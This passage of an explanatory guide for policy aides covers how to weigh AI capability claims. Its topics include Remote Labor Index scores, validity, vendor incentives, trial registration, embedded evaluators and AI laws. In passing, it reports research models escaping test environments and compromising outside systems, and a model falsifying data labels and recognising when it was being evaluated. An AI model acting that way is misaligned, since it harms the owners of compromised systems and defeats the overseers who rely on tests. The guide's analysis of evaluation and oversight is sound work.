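The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, built the RLI. They published ten of its 240 projects and kept the rest private so that developers couldn't train on them. In July 2026 they tested Fable 5, which scored 15.8 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, runs the human judging. So outsiders held the data, ran the test and judged the work for that score.

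It is harder to tell how independent the 41.3 percent result is. Anthropic doesn't say on its product page who ran the model, who judged its work, or whether Anthropic paid for the evaluation. It refers readers to the system card for methods. It marks one robotics test as "run internally", which might suggest that outsiders ran the others, but this is weak evidence because the label applies to a different row of the table.

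The private projects make it likely that the benchmark's owners were involved. Somebody apparently tested all four models on the full set of 240 projects, because 41.3 percent is 99 out of 240 and the other three scores in the row also match whole numbers of projects (43, 51 and 50). The full set includes the ten public projects, which could account for about four percentage points at most. None of this identifies the judges, so the right wording is "Anthropic reported" until the aide has confirmed who they were.

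Whether humans or an AI judged the projects could make a big difference to the score. In July the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. For Opus 4.8 the figures were 18.8 and 8.3 percent. If an AI judge's scores had exceeded human scores by the same ratios in November, a score of 41.3 percent would correspond to only about 14 to 18 percent from human judges. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used an AI judge, but a reader can't rule it out from the number alone.

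### Separate the result from the interpretation

Each RLI project has a client's brief, the necessary files and the finished work of a paid professional. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's, usually in less than 20 minutes. The AI passes if a majority think its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects the AI passes.

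The percentage of projects an agent completes can differ from the percentage of their value. In the original test, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5 percent, but professionals had earned $1,720 for those projects, or 1.2 percent of the $143,991 total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed five projects, worth $1,280 and $858 respectively.

The 41.3 percent score isn't a percentage of all remote work either. The RLI's projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, work that requires a team, such as project management, and back-end programming, which judges couldn't easily assess on a web page. If projects like those in the RLI made up half of all remote work, success on 41.3 percent of them would cover about 21 percent of the total, plus whatever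 the model could do in the untested half. Mazeika and colleagues note that even an AI that completed every project might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded.

A client who used Fable 5.2 for 100 such projects would also have to work out which 41 results were good, without the professional's version that the RLI's judges had for comparison. That checking takes human time, so even within these categories, "completed 41 percent" doesn't mean a company could do without 41 percent of its freelancers.

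The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent is too large to be luck. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no margin of error, but if the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95 percent interval around 41.3 percent would run from about 35 to 48 percent. The gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is a single project, which could be luck.

Some of the rise may come from better testing conditions. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July the testers allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. They had also added a second agent that criticized the first one's work until the first had fixed it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety had a good reason for these changes, since a weak setup understates what a model can do. But because of them, nobody can attribute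 the whole increase to the models. Fable 5.1's 17.9 percent is a better baseline for Fable 5.2, if both had the same setup.

The 94.4 percent agreement between judges that Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 may also no longer apply. Judges can agree easily when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 3 percent of the projects at random would agree on about 94 percent of them, but if they each passed 41 percent at random, they would agree on only about 52 percent. The real judges weren't guessing, but the researchers expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex, so a new figure would be more informative.

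### Ask what connects the test to the claim

The Stanford HAI brief on validating AI claims, by Olawale Salaudeen and three colleagues, suggests first asking whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. A construct is an abstract quality, such as intelligence, that people can only infer. Producing a logo that a client would accept is close to a criterion, while "the ability to do remote work" is a construct. The reader then writes down the exact claim and looks for evidence that links it to the test. The brief lists five kinds of validity to check, and the RLI illustrates all of them.

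Content validity is about whether a test covers all the relevant cases. The RLI includes a wide range of design, audio and data projects but no tutoring or project management, so its content supports a claim about certain freelance projects, not about remote work in general.

Criterion validity means agreement with a standard that people already trust. If human verdicts are the standard, the AI judge was valid only for ranking the models. Its ranking nearly matched the human one (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but it greatly overestimated how many projects the newest models had completed.

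A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. One RLI project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge who looked only at the picture would have given GPT-5.5 credit for architectural modeling when it had only shown that it could make images.

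External validity is whether a result would hold in other settings. The freelancers who supplied the RLI's projects had already finished them and provided the brief and the files, so the instructions were sufficient for the job. A client who forgets to mention something or changes the plan halfway through might get worse results from the same model.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the score, including whether it puts some groups at a disadvantage. If an employment office misread 41 percent as a forecast of job losses and steered young people away from design courses, the mistake would harm those young people.

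The brief assesses three claims about GPQA, a science benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions. Experts with PhDs answer about 65 percent of them correctly. The brief finds that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Extending that claim to other specialized sciences would require open-ended questions and more subjects, such as medicine. The brief finds the third claim, that the model can reason in general, largely unsupported. It calls its scoring subjective, and another careful reader might be stricter or more lenient. The exercise is still useful because the reader has to state the claim before judging the evidence.

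Researchers outside companies make the same kind of leap. In 2023 a widely shared paper claimed that language models had learned literal maps of the world, because its authors could work out places' coordinates from the models' internal activity. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) responded in *Position* by recovering a rough world map from a small, untrained neural network, though they made the task easier by including noisy coordinates in its inputs. Their experiment shows that recovering a map isn't enough to prove understanding, but not that language models know no geography. When a result looks impressive, a reader should ask whether a much simpler system could have produced it.

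### Look for an outside result, and count tests instead of mentions

A reader who searched for Fable 5's RLI score in July would have found it in several places, but the four reports cited here all depend on the same test, so they should add almost nothing to the reader's confidence in the score. Clark (2026) gave it as 16.1 percent in the newsletter *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, also reported it. Epoch AI is a respected research group, but its *Remote Labor Index* page takes its results from the benchmark's public leaderboards.

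The secondary sources also soon went out of date. The Center for AI Safety now gives Fable 5's score as 15.8 percent. According to 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the testing after 218 of the 240 projects. Thirty-five successes out of 218 is 16.1 percent, and 38 out of 240 is 15.8 percent, so the testers presumably finished the remaining 22 projects and found three more successes. The change is trivial, but it's a good reason to record the date when citing a web page. The Epoch AI page has a larger error in the other direction, since its description still puts current scores "in the low single-digit percentages".

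For many models, readers can look for outside tests more quickly on Evaluation Cards, the site that collects published results. Its guide for policymakers points to a section on each model's page that separates first-party from third-party results. In the guide's example, 31 percent of a leading model's results came from its developer, but some categories contained only the developer's results. The guide advises looking for corroboration before relying on such a category. A badge at the top of the page shows how many results are fully documented (14 of 39 in the guide's illustration). The site also flags when a comparison between models isn't legitimate because the setups differed.

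A policymaker can't use the site to determine whether a model is safe or complies with the law, and the site doesn't rank models. A blank means the site has no reported result, so it isn't evidence of a low score or that nothing is wrong. A result labeled third-party can still involve vendor funding. For example, Epoch AI tested o3 on FrontierMath, which OpenAI had funded.

### Give more weight to costly admissions

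A claim that hurts the company making it usually deserves more belief than one that helps. Suppose a vendor would announce 90 percent of its real strengths and 30 percent of the strengths it only imagines. An announcement is then three times as likely if the strength is real, which raises a reader's estimate from 50 percent to 75 percent. Suppose the same vendor would admit a real weakness 30 percent of the time and a nonexistent one 1 percent of the time. An admission is then 30 times as likely if the weakness is real, which raises the same initial estimate to 97 percent.

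In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had downgraded its misalignment rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A company doesn't gain customers by downgrading its own safety rating, so the downgrade is more believable than an upgrade would have been, though it is still the company's own judgment.

The rule fails when an admission does the vendor little harm. In the table with the 41.3 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9 to 51.4 percent. It's the only row in which a competitor has the top score. There's no reason to doubt those numbers, but one narrow defeat can make a favorable table look more balanced without hurting sales, so it's little evidence of whether the other rows are fair.

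It also fails when an apparent confession is partly an advertisement, as when a vendor warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking. And a speaker's interests can differ from the company's, as Yann LeCun's did when he called Meta's Llama 4 results "fudged" as he was leaving.

### A scale for grading results

The scale below is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. It grades the support for a result, using cases from earlier sections.

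| Grade | Support for the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vendor statement without method | OpenAI's account of 10,000 agents working for 88 hours |
| 2 | Vendor result with a published method, unchecked | Google's training run with the accidental penalty |
| 3 | Outsiders examined the vendor's evidence | METR's review of Anthropic's risk report |
| 4 | One outside party ran its own test | AISI's simulated network attack with Claude Mythos Preview |
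| 5 | Reproduced by independent parties, or open for anyone to check | The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in Lean |

Fable 5's 15.8 percent result gets a 4 because the benchmark's creators tested the model. The 41.3 percent result gets a 2 because the benchmark is published, and would move up to a 4 if Scale Labs confirmed that it had run and judged the test. A low grade isn't evidence that a result is false. Many correct results start at 1 or 2 because nobody else has had time to check them, and an aide facing an urgent decision may have to use a low-graded result.

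The grade doesn't apply to conclusions people draw from the result. Even a GPQA score graded 5 wouldn't show that the model reasons well about law.

### Write the sentence so that its source survives

A poor citation would read, "AI can now do 41 percent of remote work, up from 2.5 percent last year (Anthropic, 2026)." The source appears only in parentheses, where the next writer can cut it without changing the rest of the sentence. The citation also generalizes from one model to "AI" and from a set of freelance projects to "remote work".

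A sound version might read, "Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 model matched or beat a paid professional on 41.3 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that excludes teamwork and contact with clients. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the benchmark appeared in October 2025, and testing conditions have changed since." A note could give the date the aide read Anthropic's product page and add that the page doesn't identify the judges.

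If the memo has room for only one line, the aide should keep the details that could change a decision. The aide can drop the effort setting, since few legislators would vote differently because of it, but should keep the company's name and the words "freelance projects": "Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41 percent of a benchmark's freelance projects to a professional standard." Because the company is the subject of the sentence, anyone who shortens it further has to deliberately leave out the number's source.

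## Which rules and institutions could make the evidence more reliable?

The legislative aide can put a company's name back into a sentence but can't recover a test that the company ran and never published. Uncovering that test requires a rule that commits the company, before it knows the result, to disclosing it, or an outsider with the power to inspect the company's tests. The table lists the main failures, a safeguard against each, and an easy way around that safeguard.

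| Failure | Safeguard | Easy way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | Register evaluations in advance | Run the test privately before registering it |
| Contamination | Outsiders keep the test questions | Save the questions when the model takes the test |
| Industrial selection | Fund evaluators at arm's length | Invite back only the friendly ones |
| Lost provenance | Declare interests | Leave ties out, since few editors check |
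| Vendor control of data | Legal protection and data access for researchers | Limit what they may publish |
| False advertising | Penalties for unsupported claims | Treat a small fine as a business cost |

Medicine has tried several of these, and it has the most evidence on registration.

### Heart trials before and after registration

To register a trial, researchers file a public plan before it starts, naming the primary outcome that will decide whether the treatment worked. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large, government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two did. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing, and none of the earlier teams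 had.

The likely explanation is that researchers could once measure many things and emphasize whichever result was best. Kaplan and Irvin offer some direct evidence for this, since 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their primary outcome afterward, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate of 57 percent.

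The before-and-after comparison still doesn't prove that registration caused the drop. Registration arrived for every trial at once, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop equally well. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, so patients taking a placebo in a later trial were probably getting better treatment, which left a new drug less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some alternatives. Placebos were about as common in both periods, and industry money can't explain a fall in good results, because 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. But they had no group of unregistered trials from the same years for comparison.

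The outcomes measured in the trials also changed, but this doesn't seem to explain the drop. About half of the earlier trials judged success by signs such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, while most of the later ones counted heart attacks, deaths and similar events, which are harder to prevent. Yet among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list that counted such events, seven of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

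Other studies make better comparisons. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) examines psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. According to HT World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*, this sponsorship effect has shrunk since 2005, when preregistration began to be required. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) found a suspicious jump in the number of results just past the 5 percent significance threshold among trials without preregistration, but not among preregistered trials. Preregistration therefore probably reduces selective reporting, though nobody knows how much of the change in heart trials it caused.

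### How registration and disclosure fail

Many researchers register clinical trials late. *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* found that only 59 percent of trials were registered in advance. In *Associations between industry involvement and study characteristics*, trials with industry involvement did better than the others, with 83 percent registered in advance compared with 70 percent.

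A company can register a trial on time and still get flattering results, because it can plan a favorable comparison in advance. NEJM Clinician summarizes a study of more than 500 registered drug trials in which industry-funded trials were the most likely to report positive outcomes. Registration also does little to control how authors describe a result. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* covered 137 reports on new cancer drugs, 54 of them from trials registered before the year of publication. Eighty reports had a significant primary result in the drug's favor, but 98 drew favorable conclusions. At least 18 reports therefore drew a favorable conclusion without a significant result in the drug's favor on the primary outcome.

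Researchers can also depart from their plans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that one study in Meta's research with academics on the 2020 election disclosed three dozen departures. They are wary of registered reports, in which a journal promises to publish a study before seeing its results. A company that already holds the data could check the results first and propose only the studies with results it likes.

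Disclosure depends on authors remembering, or choosing, to disclose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received the company's awards or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. These figures don't give a rate of nondisclosure, because one counts people and the other counts papers. More direct evidence comes from articles whose authors reported industry funding but declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest prompting authors several times, keeping a database of interests that journals share, and retracting papers whose authors hide their ties.

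Even with full disclosure, readers must decide how much to discount an article's findings. All the later heart-trial articles with a disclosure section reported a consulting tie between an author and industry, so knowing that such a tie existed didn't help readers choose between them.

### Registering an AI test

Suppose a vendor's new model is only as good as a rival's, so each of 20 benchmarks is a coin toss between them. The vendor can expect to win about ten and can publish a launch table that shows only those wins. If it had registered all 20 benchmarks beforehand, readers would know that the other results were missing.

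Registering a test in advance does little for AI unless an outsider runs the test. A drug trial involves hundreds of patients and is hard to run in secret, but a vendor can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score and then register the test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that a company send its nearly finished model to an auditor at least a week before launch and say which tests it wants. The auditor would commit to publishing the results on launch day. If the company preferred its own test harness, the auditor could run that and a standard one, and report both scores.

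The proposal acknowledges that it's hard to verify whether the submitted model is the one the public later gets, which was the problem with Llama 4. The company would also still choose the tests, probably after trying them in private. Choosing them would help the company less if an auditor added a few tests of its own.

Keeping the questions secret is difficult too. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company can record every question an evaluator sends. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the conflict between an evaluator that wants to protect its test and a company that wants to protect its model. The paper explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to protect both. Until such methods are practical, an evaluator has to rely on the company's promise not to keep the questions, or write new ones for each test.

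### Permission to look

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school, with its own experts on AI governance, that was offered a license prohibiting any "test or review" of a new AI product. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, so it may have had more bargaining power than it realized. A US federal agency could not have accepted such a term for a high-stakes system, because White House budget office rules require agencies to remain able to test the AI they buy.

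Researchers who aren't customers have less protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies and notes that a company can restrict the accounts researchers need for testing. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* discusses a safe harbor, which would protect people who test a system in good faith from legal action. Researchers might want this protection given what has happened in social media, where X told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

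A safe harbor helps outsiders examine only what they can access. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it.

Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws seven kinds of policy options from the history of tobacco, drugs and chemicals. Two of them conflict. Limiting confidentiality would expose more of what a company knows, while expanding legal privileges could encourage a company to investigate harms, since its lawyers would have less reason to fear what the researchers wrote down. If lawyers did tell Meta's researchers not to collect data on children, more disclosure without expanded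 privileges would have given them another reason to give that instruction. The paper also lists mandatory experiments, which would prevent companies from avoiding evidence of harm by choosing not to look for it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In May 2024, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found only one recent case of a leading developer giving an outside evaluator access to a model before release, and that access was minimal. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reported that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had trouble getting any access. By September 2026, several leading companies had called for outsiders to work on their premises as "embedded evaluators". Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

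Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure that promised access produces useful results. A test of OpenAI's Astra model shows why access alone may not be enough. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a nearly final version. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra indicated in 41 to 51 percent of samples that it thought it was being evaluated, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

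Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model also comes too late to catch problems that arise during development, such as an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo benefits if companies accept this argument, but its own three-day test supports it.

On November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Two months earlier, more than 100 researchers and others had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from a group of twelve evaluation organizations. The table compares the letter's conditions with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

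| | Forum's minimum | Transluce's six-week pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after time-limited redaction for a few listed reasons | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |
| Unreleased models | No general exception | No published results |
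| Money | No reward that depends on findings; funding that survives bad news | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the researcher Sydney Von Arx, who complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

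OpenAI has a large say in what outside assessors examine. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company named four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work in September. According to the plan quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. METR will be able to say a good deal about that run but very little about others. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

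Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a month. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because what employees say informally can be wrong, but it gives the company some control over the evidence.

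The best feature of these terms is that the evaluators may describe them. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits essential. Readers who know what an evaluator couldn't see can allow for it, whereas doctors reading about antidepressants didn't know which trials were missing. Transluce's full findings will also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is supposed to be independent but is still part of the OpenAI organization, so sending the same report to a regulator would be a stronger check.

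### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that takes no money from vendors needs another source of funding. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members depend heavily on AI-industry billionaires and their foundations, and that people move back and forth between evaluators and industry. The head of Guidelight, a Forum member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

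In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds large gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independence. He says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under test and, during the evaluation, offers him a job at four times his salary.

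Bak-Coleman goes too far in describing the evaluations as clearly captured, since a captured evaluator would be unlikely to criticize Anthropic's August risk report as METR did. His point about future access is harder to rebut. Companies can use access for industrial selection, just as they can use grants. A company doesn't have to censor a critical evaluator if it can choose another one next year, and the public would never learn about the ones it didn't invite.

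A regulator could reduce developers' influence over evaluators by assigning the evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all large developers. An evaluator would then risk nothing by displeasing the company it assesses. The fee would have to fund evaluators who are competent as well as independent. CDT (2025), a digital rights group, ranks assessments by their independence and notes that insiders, who rank low, have the direct access that makes a thorough assessment possible.

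### What people proposed in 2020, and what exists now

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* made ten recommendations in April 2020. The first was to set up a task force on how to conduct and fund outside audits. Others included hiring people to attack a company's own systems (red teaming), paying people who find bias and safety flaws, sharing reports of AI incidents, and measuring a single project's computing power in great detail.

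Several of the 2020 report's proposals now exist in some form. Miles Brundage, one of its lead authors, launched an auditing institute called AVERI in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Seven leading companies promised in 2023 to do red teaming. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for disclosing its models' misbehavior, with six initial reports. Compute measurement has progressed less. Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which is far less detailed than the accounting the 2020 report proposed.

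### What the law requires

Most outside evaluation is still voluntary, but legislators have begun to require parts of it.

| Law | What it does about outside checks | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories give qualified outside evaluators access to their riskiest models | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | January 2026 |
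| New York RAISE Act | No audit duty; developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue commission outside audits and publish summaries | January 2028 |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, and it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code also has exceptions, including one for a company that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. That company must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

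Of the American laws in the table, only Illinois's requires companies to hire outside auditors. But it calls for compliance audits, which check whether a company followed the rules that apply to it. A company could pass by following a weak safety plan. The company also commissions the audit, so it can presumably choose the auditor.

SB 53 addresses manufactured certainty more directly by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. It also protects certain employees who report such risks. Neither provision covers inflated scores on coding benchmarks.

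The federal government has relied on testing agreements that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* says the center's tests may be rigorous but doubts that they are independent of industry. Someone who helped set up the federal effort in 2023 writes in Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the small team never had the funding or access to work inside the leading companies. The White House also planned a separate evaluation framework in 2026. Cato Institute (2026) objected that the government would not reveal the criteria, the companies covered or the reasons for any result. The public would then have to trust the government as well as the vendor.

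International promises are even looser. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The Next Web reported that the agreement promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits. A company could do no testing, say that none was appropriate, and nobody could show that it had broken its promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

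### Penalties for claims without evidence

Regulators can already challenge some AI claims under ordinary advertising law. In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In independent testing on general-purpose text, the tool was 53 percent accurate, where random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. According to the FTC, Workado had trained or tuned the tool's model to work only on academic writing.

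The settlement, final in August 2025, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for such claims, keep that evidence and tell its customers about the case, but it didn't include a fine. The rule is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on the party that has the data. But it comes after people have bought the product, and it works best for claims that are easy to test. The FTC could test a text detector far more easily than it could verify whether 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours.

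The size of the penalty also matters. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in every 53 minutes. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For the same company, the maximum would be $300 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

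### Costs and objections

Waiting a week for outside checks before launch is a modest delay for a model that will be on sale for a year, but a thorough assessment takes longer, as Apollo's four-month pilot with OpenAI suggests. OpenAI's principles also give companies time, before publication, to fix the problems that assessors find. That is fair for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but companies need a deadline, because with unlimited time to respond they could block publication.

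Some findings should stay secret, like the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in the internet's cryptography. The Forum's letter allows redactions for security and public safety, but also for intellectual property, which is much easier to interpret broadly. METR's account of how AI had sped up Anthropic's research leaves out much of the best evidence because it is commercially confidential, not because it could be misused. A government evaluator could read such evidence without publishing it and say whether it supports the company's conclusion, if people trust the evaluator.

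Fixed costs favor big companies. A $2 million assessment would take 0.4 percent of annual revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 20 percent from one that earns $10 million. Illinois avoids this with its revenue threshold, but that leaves the claims of small vendors unexamined, even though they exaggerate too.

Standards meant to restrain companies can also hurt their critics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that independent researchers often have to reanalyze existing social media data, and some advocates of preregistration consider such analyses unsuited to it. Editors who insist on registration could then dismiss that work as exploratory while accepting a company's registered experiment on millions of users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose taking researchers' limited access into account when judging independent studies.

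An outside check can also create too much confidence. The FTC's tar test was official and its measurements were accurate, and cigarette companies advertised the results for four decades. Calling an AI model "independently tested" could also make people too confident in it, especially if the announcement leaves out that the test lasted three days.
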